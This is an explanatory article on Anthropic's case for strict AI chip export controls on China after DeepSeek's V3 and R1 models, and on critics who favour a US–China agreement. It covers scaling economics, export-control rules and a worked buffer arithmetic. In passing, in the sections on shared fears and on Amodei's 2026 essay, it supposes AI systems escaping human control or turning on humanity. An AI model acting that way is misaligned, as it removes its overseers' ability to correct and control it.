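# Anthropic's case for stricter chip export controls on China, and its critics who want a US–China agreement

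## Chips, export controls and two responses to AI risk

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has argued publicly since early 2025 that the United States should stop China from buying advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects very powerful AI soon, thinks it could do catastrophic harm, and wants democracies to be ahead of China when it arrives. Some of his critics are just as afraid of catastrophe, but they think chip restrictions deepen the rivalry between the United States and China and so make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits to AI.

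### Why frontier AI runs on compute

Compute is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. To train a language model, a developer feeds it trillions of fragments of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts the text well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Around 2020 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, documented that results get smoothly better across a wide range of tasks as a developer scales up the training. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, illustrates these "scaling laws" with invented round numbers. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. So far developers have kept paying for these tenfold increases.

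Spending on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build them) has grown accordingly. The research group Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

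Only part of this money pays for the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead. Developers also need compute for inference, which is running the model for users. Inference has become more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) explains that these models give better answers when they use more compute to reach them. A developer short of chips might therefore build one good model and still fall behind, because it can run fewer experiments for the next model and serve fewer customers with the current one.

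Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw video game graphics, which, like training an AI model, requires a huge number of simple calculations at once. The best cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. In January 2025, Kahn put its share of AI computing in data centres at more than 80%, or perhaps 98% excluding the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Nvidia dominates partly because a large community of developers writes for CUDA, its own programming system, and will not switch quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, of which only Huawei is Chinese.

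Factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make the most advanced AI chips for American designers, using machines that very few companies can build. The most advanced of these machines print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and come from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, this should in principle keep China from making the newest generations of chips. Governments control chipmaking equipment separately from chips. Some years ago CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many things needed to make them. That near-monopoly makes export controls an option. Huawei's chips have since weakened it, though people disagree about how much.

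### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of goods abroad or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics. Many of these items have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a controlled destination must apply to the Bureau for a licence. For some buyers the Bureau declares a "presumption of denial" in advance, which means it will almost certainly refuse the application.

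The Bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and American firms need a licence to sell them controlled goods. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this list and the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule can therefore restrict what a factory in Taiwan sells to organisations on the list.

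Violating export controls can be expensive. In July 2025 Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. But the controls have gaps. American officials have had trouble inspecting buyers in China, and a listing covers only the parts of a firm that it names. After Huawei was listed, it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and Honor resumed licensing American technology. Chip designers can also make products that fall just below whatever limit the Bureau sets.

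Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall outside the first sweeping controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The Bureau added advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the Control List, citing military and human-rights reasons but not the safety of AI itself. Nvidia's A100 and H100 now needed a licence, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed at which chips pass data to one another to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau dropped that speed from the test and added a limit on "performance density", roughly the computing power a chip packs into its area. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered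 in China, even if a branch elsewhere placed the order. Nvidia then made the H20, whose sale the US government restricted and then allowed again in 2025.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, owned by a hedge fund called High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best American models at the time. Its reported training cost was surprisingly low. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report excludes all earlier research and experiments from this figure.

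Part of the saving came from mixture of experts, a design in which a model consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each fragment of text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's published size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the figure DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore looks like very good engineering within the known scaling laws rather than a way around the need for compute, and those laws imply that more chips would have produced a better model.

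On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, a reasoning model whose performance it described as "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model. Its engineers started from V3 and had it attempt mathematics and coding problems with answers a computer could check, then reinforced whatever led to correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training alone raised an early version's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it. It also released a free assistant, which reached the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported.

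On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms as Nvidia loses nearly $600b* (2025). Investors had priced Nvidia on the belief that better AI would always need more of its best chips. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster, but DeepSeek had produced a model of similar quality with about 2,000 weaker chips. The news also shook the common assumption that Chinese AI was years behind. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also welcomed the cheaper methods, according to Nolan's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025). The leaders of both parties on the House Select Committee on China took a harder line. In April they published a report that called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security,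 and demanded answers from Nvidia about its chips.

People drew opposite lessons about export controls from DeepSeek's success. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied on a podcast that however much a developer can do with few chips, it can do more with many. Kahn, who quoted them both, sided with Brundage. He also noted that many researchers doubted DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he had information that DeepSeek had secretly got access to 50,000 H100s. If that was right, the fault lay in enforcement, and the policy itself might still be sound. Two days after the crash, Amodei published his essay arguing that DeepSeek's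 success made the controls more important.

### Two responses to the same fear

Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI (Willison, 2025) before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its declared mission. The company builds frontier models and warns that such models could be extremely dangerous. People who share that worry think an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, escape human control, or set off a war between governments that each expect the other to gain a decisive advantage from it. They disagree about what the United States should do about China.

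Some want democracies to stay ahead in AI because a developer with a comfortable lead can spend months on testing and safeguards, which it would have strong reason to skip if a rival were close behind. An authoritarian government with the strongest AI could also use it for repression or military dominance. Since China cannot yet make enough good chips, export controls look like the most direct way to keep the democracies' lead.

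Coordination advocates want the United States and China to restrain themselves together, because they see the race itself as the main source of danger. If each government fears the other is about to pull ahead, neither will slow down, and one might even attack the other's data centres. Safety rules that bind only one of the two leading AI powers will not protect anyone for long, so these advocates give priority to an agreement. They also worry that Beijing will take chip controls as proof that Washington wants to hold China down.

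Amodei gave a version of the first view in a late 2024 essay, where he proposed that a "coalition of democracies" should win a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025, takes the second view. It calls for a standing US–China channel on advanced AI and argues that no worldwide safety regime can work without Chinese participation. It also objects at length to the costs to chip companies, which is a separate matter from safety. The essay points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

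Many people want to keep the best chips out of China and also open negotiations with Beijing. Amodei's coalition was meant to end in a bargain in which countries outside it would give up competing and receive the benefits of AI in return. The Cairo Review article criticises the controls but asks for talks that might ease some of them, such as those on inference hardware, to build confidence. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic, other organisations that support restrictions on compute, and a number of Chinese researchers took part in a meeting in Singapore that led to a shared list of priorities for safety research. People who want both controls and negotiations disagree about which should give way if the two conflict, and about whether a shortage of chips would make China more or less willing to negotiate.

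## Amodei's argument after DeepSeek

Amodei had called for tighter chip controls two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. On 6 January 2025, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021 and chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming administration to expect AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most sciences by 2027. They thought gains in AI would probably compound, so that whoever advanced most over the next four years would be much stronger for decades.

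Amodei and Pottinger's chip proposals mostly aimed to stop China from getting around the controls. Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import the best American chips. The two wanted Washington to track exported hardware, and to supply data centres in such countries only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. Sceptics said other countries would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's chips were much worse, and that China seemed to have none to spare, since there were no notable clusters of them abroad.

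As evidence that the controls worked, they cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. They did not name him, but the remark fits Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In a July 2024 interview he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

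By late January, Liang seemed to have overcome his obstacle. Amodei replied in an essay on 29 January that the controls were now "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". The first half of the essay covers the economics of training, on which his political conclusion depends.

### Why cheaper training does not reduce the need for chips

Amodei describes three tendencies in AI development, one of which is scaling. In his hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in training spending adds 20 points to a model's score on coding tasks. He thinks such an increase may amount to the difference in skill between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

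Efficiency also improves all the time. Engineers find ways to get the same result from less computing, and Amodei calls the size of each gain a "compute multiplier". Frontier companies often find small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x, and once in a while one of 10x. A 2x gain shifts the whole curve, so that a model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and one that solves 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million. A simple formula fits these figures:

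score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C)

Here C is the training cost in millions of dollars and m is the multiplier. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend and finds a 2x gain. It can build the same model, which solves 60% of the tasks, for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million on one that solves about 66%. Amodei claims that companies choose the better model, and then usually raise the budget too, because a smarter system is worth much more than it costs.

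Businesses behaved this way in early 2025. CSIS reports that after the DeepSeek news, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres that year, nearly 50% more than in 2024. The price of renting an H100 also rose. Economists call the general pattern Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

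The formula also shows why DeepSeek's efficiency gains do not weaken the case for controls. If two companies use the same methods and one has ten times the other's compute, the multiplier m cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap is 20 points both before and after an efficiency gain. DeepSeek had published nearly all its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim make this point in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from RAND, an American research institute. This step of the argument does not depend on how much DeepSeek spent.

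Amodei's argument depends on both sides having the same methods. If Chinese engineers kept a fivefold efficiency gain to themselves, a tenfold American advantage in chips would amount to only a twofold one. American companies keep secrets too, and CSIS thinks they already knew some of DeepSeek's discoveries.

Amodei's argument also concerns relative position, but some dangers depend on reaching a fixed level. He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. RAND describes two trends that together produce the same rate. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, and better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years. At that rate, a model that needs a million chips today will need 250,000 in a year and about 60,000 in two. A country with a twentieth of its rival's chips would therefore reach any given level a little over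 two years later, or sooner if its stock of chips grew faster than its rival's. On Amodei's own numbers, then, controls delay China in reaching a given capability but cannot prevent it.

The remaining tendency is that companies sometimes change what they scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly trained models on more and more internet text. In 2024 they added a second stage, the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, but everyone was still spending little on it. Raising spending on that stage from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could make a good reasoning model if they started with a strong base model. Amodei calls this a "crossover point" and expects it to end as spending on the new stage climbs into the billions.

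The chip consultancy SemiAnalysis explained R1 the same way in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) and also expected the gap to widen again. But it doubted that R1 itself was cheap. DeepSeek's R1 paper left out the compute used, and SemiAnalysis thought the training data alone must have taken a lot. The shared explanation of R1 is awkward for Amodei, because every new method of this kind starts on the part of its curve where progress takes little compute, so a rival with few chips can keep up. If new methods arrive often, the company with the most chips will keep losing some of its advantage.

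### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

Amodei thought that V3, the base model, was the real achievement and that R1 mostly repeated what OpenAI had done. He praised V3's engineering, particularly its handling of the "key-value cache", the memory in which a model stores its calculations on the text so far. Patel and colleagues estimated that V3's approach reduced the memory needed for this by about 93%.

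Amodei rejected the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train. Sonnet was trained seven to ten months before DeepSeek's V3 and was still better on many tests, especially real-world coding. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

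He then estimated how much cheaper V3 should have been. If costs fall about 4x a year, a model as good as Sonnet should cost about a quarter as much a year later. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, by his estimate 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that it performed like a model trained with half the effective compute. A model like V3 should therefore cost about an eighth (4 × 2 = 8) as much as the American models of a year before, which would make DeepSeek's cost "on-trend at best".

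Both inputs are guesses, so the table below includes other values. The last column multiplies DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million by the expected ratio to show what the older American model would have had to cost for V3 to be exactly on trend.

| Assumptions | Expected cost ratio | Implied cost of the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 4x a year, one year apart, V3 2x behind (Amodei's figures) | 8x | $45 million |
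| The same, but seven to ten months apart | 4.5x to 6.3x | $25–35 million |
| Costs fall 3x a year, one year apart, V3 2x behind | 6x | $33 million |
| Costs fall 4x a year, one year apart, V3 equal in quality | 4x | $22 million |

The 3x figure, which CSIS cites, is Epoch AI's estimate for better algorithms and model designs alone. Every row gives a cost that could be called a few tens of millions of dollars, so Amodei's conclusion holds across the table. The test is also loose because he would not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $50 million, and V3 was as good as DeepSeek's own tests suggested, DeepSeek trained V3 for a ninth of Sonnet's cost when the trend predicted a quarter. That would put DeepSeek about a factor of two ahead of the trend, which is impressive but far from the popular story. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because his company sells Sonnet.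 Still, CSIS reached the same conclusion about the trend and agreed that the new development was a Chinese company being the first to show the expected fall in cost.

The training run was also a small part of what DeepSeek had spent. Amodei relied on SemiAnalysis's report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's "Hopper" chips, the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. He had earlier told interviewers that all of them were H100s, and he corrected this in a footnote. He valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the big American AI companies had only two to three times as many. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

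### The reply that the controls had failed

Many people drew the opposite conclusion. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued, much like Angela Zhang, that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to be efficient. It added that once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the efficient methods and the hardware. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also treated R1 as a sign of how quickly Beijing could innovate around the restrictions. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) still used DeepSeek as its example of laboratories adapting to the controls, though it accepted that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

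Amodei answered that DeepSeek had not been much more constrained by chip supply than its American competitors, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. The timing supports him. DeepSeek's parent company bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which matched the H100 in computing power and which Chinese companies could buy legally for a year. American officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip for China under the 2022 rules, according to CSIS. But Nvidia could slow down an existing chip by blowing tiny fuses on it after manufacture. The Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month or two but did not correct it until October 2023. RAND argues that if the rules had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have less than a sixth of an H100's computing power.

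So DeepSeek is a poor test of the controls, and that should count against Amodei's own use of it too. He claims that its mixture of chips shows the controls "actually working and adapting", because otherwise the company would have had only H100s. But the mixture shows only that the controls changed which chips it bought. Three weeks earlier, he and Pottinger had cited a complaint like Liang's as evidence that the embargo was having an effect, which is odd if DeepSeek was hardly constrained. The two statements are consistent if the shortage mattered little for V3 but would matter much more for its successors. Amodei probably believed this, since he predicted in a footnote that the gap in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and it makes his case a forecast about later models.

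The idea that scarcity breeds innovation is partly right. Several of V3's techniques suit chips with slow connections, and CSIS concedes that the controls pushed DeepSeek towards that kind of work. But this does not mean China gained overall. Every leading company was already pursuing efficiency, and DeepSeek's parent did so before the controls existed. RAND adds that if having less compute produced better ideas, small start-ups would lead the field, but the leaders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on chips. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Liang said the restrictions made Chinese companies use two to four times the computing power for the same result.

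Amodei took no position in the essay on whether DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said the same day that it was reviewing signs of this. A year later Anthropic made distillation part of its defence of the controls. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It wrote that people wrongly take such companies' rapid progress as proof that the controls fail, when much of that progress comes from American models.

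This explanation differs from the one Amodei gave in January 2025, when he credited talented engineers and the normal trend. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, under 1%, and Anthropic does not connect them to V3 or R1. If distillation works as well as Anthropic fears, it also weakens the link between chips and leadership, because a country with few chips can buy or steal some of the capability it would have gained from them. Anthropic answers that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips too.

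### From chips to a unipolar world

The second half of the essay turns these economics into policy. Amodei reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026–2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China will get them only if export controls fail.
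4. If it does, both countries will have such AI. In this "bipolar" world China might put more talent, money and attention into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead in everything.
5. If it does not, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while. In this "unipolar" world they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

He concludes that well-enforced controls are the most important factor in deciding which world we get.

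DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at $1 billion come to $20,000 each, so a million would cost $20 billion. Amodei used this difference in scale to argue against the claim that China can always smuggle what it needs. People can hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but hiding $10 billion is hard, and a million chips may be physically difficult to move. Evidence on smuggling at the time supports his argument quite well. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information talked to people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of sales above $100 million, according to CSIS. At $20,000 a chip, $100 million buys 5,000 chips, so smuggling a million would take about 200 networks of that size.

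Besides smuggling chips, China could still buy some legally. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s for the Chinese market in nine months. A million H20s have only about as much raw computing power as 150,000 H100s, but they are good at running finished models, and Amodei wanted them banned. Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries. A data centre in a third country can import its chips openly and hide only who its customer is, so the difficulty of hiding a million chips does little to prevent this. Amodei's op-ed with Pottinger aimed to close this loophole.

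Finally, China could make its own chips. In a footnote, Amodei dismissed that possibility for the near future, and RAND agreed that Huawei was falling further behind. But RAND also noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of chip dies for Huawei in breach of the rules. In February 2025 Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's supply of advanced chips. CSIS thought the controls could at best slow Chinese chipmaking and smuggling.

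*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that China and several other countries could by default steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. One charitable reply was that they would still lack the compute to run enough copies to compete. That seems right as far as it goes, and it gives the controls a purpose regardless of who trains the model first. But Amodei describes a unipolar world in which only the democracies have such models, whereas in the reply's scenario both sides would have them and the democracies would be able to run more copies.

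### What the last two steps depend on

Even if every factual claim about chips is correct, the United States and its allies gain only a head start. The conclusion that this head start would be decisive depends on two further claims, and the calculations about chips support neither.

The first is that AI will speed up its own development. Amodei says only that because AI systems can eventually help to build smarter ones, there is "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead becomes durable. If China follows the same path as the United States ten months behind, and efficiency improves 4x a year, the United States would be ahead by a factor of about 3. If AI researchers working at machine speed pushed that rate to 100x a year, the same ten months would put it ahead by a factor of about 46. China would still be ten months behind, but the difference in what the two sides could do would be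 far larger. If progress instead levelled off, China would catch up ten months later and the advantage would be gone. A lasting lead therefore requires acceleration, and probably also some use of the advantage while it is large. Amodei does not explain what that use would be.

A unipolar world would also require that AI methods not spread abroad, but an engineer in China whose rebuttal circulated widely there thought they would. In the translation published in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, he grants that the controls will delay some Chinese breakthroughs. But he compares AI to energy or cloud computing, which eventually spread everywhere, and thinks that open papers and shared code have already put it beyond any one country's control. This is a good objection to a permanent unipolar world, but it has less force against a temporary one if what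 happens during that time matters enough.

Amodei's other claim is that China would gain military superiority if its AI were as good as America's. He bases this on China's ability to direct resources and its industrial base, but he does not show how large the effect would be. In *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, the technology news site 404 Media points out that American AI companies were doing military work as well. OpenAI, for example, had already partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. The article's writer would rather live under American AI than Chinese AI if those were the only options, but doubts that they are.

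*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes the same inference in a later Amodei essay, which mentions AI-driven drones. Bauschard writes that somebody has to find the minerals for those drones, build the factories and train the engineers, and that a better model does none of this by itself. He asks which capability a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. The criticism is fair, but it weakens Amodei's fifth step more than his fourth. If factories matter that much, China's factories are a reason to fear a bipolar world, as Amodei said. They are also a reason to doubt that a few months' lead in AI would let the United States dominate, unless AI had become powerful enough to make up for them.

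Both claims therefore depend on predictions about how powerful AI will be. Somebody who expects a self-improving "country of geniuses" in a data centre within a couple of years has good reason to care a great deal about a ten-month lead. The lead matters less to somebody who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, and that person can accept everything Amodei says about training costs without wanting a ban on chip sales.

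In January 2025, Amodei's argument was almost entirely about power between states. He called the controls existentially important, but the essay never uses the word "safety", and he does not claim that a lead would give anyone time to test a model. According to a footnote, the goal is to keep authoritarian governments from military dominance while still letting them share in the medical and scientific benefits. Amodei and Pottinger come closest to discussing safety when they ask the government to assess the national-security threats from AI systems.

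The month after his 2025 essay, Amodei discussed DeepSeek's willingness to give out information about bioweapons in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) listed chip controls and transparency laws among the measures that "safety advocates (including Anthropic)" had been pursuing. But the 2025 essay treats very powerful AI as a tool that does what its owner wants. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to outweigh every other source of national power.

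## Why a lead is supposed to make AI safer

Amodei's DeepSeek essay left out safety, but the subject came up near the start of his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how he had come to support export controls after warning for years about AI races. Amodei answered that the two positions were compatible. He still feared a race, especially one in which the United States and China were level at every stage. AI has so much economic and military value, he said, that both countries would have good reason to keep pushing ahead, and neither could stop to check what it had built without risking falling behind.

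Amodei had already seen how this affected lawmaking. When American legislators proposed measuring or restricting the risks of AI, opponents said that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. He called this argument "absolutely correct". But a country with a lead can slow down a little and still be in front. If the United States were two years ahead, he suggested, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

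He also explained why he wanted the lead to come from chip controls. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, which partly defeats the purpose of the lead. Slowing the rival down widens the gap without rushing anyone at home. This is probably the best reason for someone worried about safety to prefer chip controls over, for example, subsidies for American AI companies.

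### Laws at home, anarchy abroad

American AI companies also race each other, so a national lead doesn't by itself give any of them time to take precautions. Amodei argues that Congress can put them all under the same law, so that each company knows its competitors are taking the same precautions. He thinks even the threat of a law helps, because one company's good behaviour makes the careless ones an obvious target for regulators.

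Anthropic's own history suggests that good examples are not enough. Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Amodei offered the story as proof of Anthropic's sincerity. It shows that a company will sometimes give up a lead for safety's sake, but also that this achieves little when a competitor is just behind.

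Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a promise. He thought the United States should still try to cooperate. But as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety, and he believed China had only partly kept its climate commitments. He could imagine treaties making things 10% safer, and wanted to "seize that 10%".

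Amodei thought only very strong evidence of danger would change this. If it became clear that AI threatened every country, the two governments might agree to much more. He told people who want a pause that their "number one task" should be to produce that evidence. He was a little more hopeful at the CFR event, where he compared the risk of AI acting against human interests to nuclear proliferation, on which rival states have managed limited cooperation.

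The nuclear comparison weakens Amodei's contrast between home and abroad. Governments have kept some arms agreements with no authority above them, because each side could check on the other and respond to cheating. A treaty on AI would therefore depend on each party being able to verify that the other is complying. He is also comparing a law that Congress could pass with a treaty that two governments could sign, and in early 2025 the United States had neither.

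### The arithmetic of a buffer

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States should aim for a lead of about two years, the largest he could imagine. He thought Chinese chips would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. He worried more about theft. Anthropic grades its security by AI safety levels, and in early 2025 it was at level 2, which is ordinary for a technology company. Level 3 should stop strong criminal groups, and only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop governments. Algorithms are even easier to steal than models. At the CFR event he described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said that spies might already be getting them.

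An invented example shows what a buffer, the part of a lead that the leader can safely give up, could buy. Count progress in months, where one month is what the leader used to achieve in a month at full pace. Suppose the rival is 8 months behind and moves at the same speed. The leader now halves its pace for a year to work on safety. It gains 6 months of progress while the rival gains 12, so its lead falls from 8 months to 2. If chip controls hold the rival to three quarters of its former pace, the rival gains only 9 months and the lead falls to 5. In general:

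new lead = old lead − months elapsed × (rival's pace − leader's pace)

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 8 months |
| Half | Full | 2 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 5 months |
| Full | Three quarters | 11 months |

Without controls, the leader could stay at half pace for 16 months before the rival caught up. Controls would double that to 32 months, assuming they cut the rival's speed by a quarter. If they cut it by only 5%, the lead after a year at half pace would be 2.6 months, hardly better than with no controls.

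The example also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that learns by distilling the leader's models or reading its papers will have less to copy when the leader slows down, so the leader will lose less of its lead than the table suggests.

The main objection to Anthropic's argument is that export controls do nothing to make the leader slow down. The controls are the same in the last two rows, but the leader finishes the year 5 months ahead if it slowed down and 11 months ahead if it didn't. A leader could keep the extra months as a bigger lead and be no more careful than before.

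### *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei published his fullest version of the argument, an essay of about 20,000 words called *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in a data centre around 2027. He worries that it might turn on humanity, help terrorists make biological weapons, or give a government the means to rule forever. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power and democracies second, and he also includes AI companies.

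Near the end he describes a "genuine tension" between taking care and staying ahead. He writes that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He does not see how anyone could convince those countries to stop, given the value of the technology and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

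But he does see a path to "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI development. Democracies would slow autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. In a footnote, he says a longer delay is impossible because China will eventually make its own chips. Those few years would give democracies "a buffer that they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully", though they would still have to move fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies. Industry standards and regulation would manage the race between companies within the democracies.

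So the essay asks for a buffer but rules out most ways of using it. Amodei does not say how much moderation counts as slight, and in the ChinaTalk interview he had been willing to imagine using a quarter of the lead. He does, however, see a "decent chance" that much stronger action will eventually be justified, if evidence of a specific and imminent danger appears. He publicly held this position until September 2026, when he called for slower progress.

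His argument against a slowdown by democracies alone is much stronger than his argument against one that includes China. If only the democracies slow down, they lose their lead, as the arithmetic above shows. His only objection to a joint slowdown is that nobody could enforce it, which he states in half a sentence.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with this part. He thought the two countries could verify and enforce a deal to slow down, but lacked the political will. Such a deal would probably be harder than the easiest arms control treaties, but some versions would be simple, such as each side destroying a large fraction of its compute. He also disliked Amodei's language about autocracies, which seemed to him to encourage those countries to race harder and to make deals less likely.

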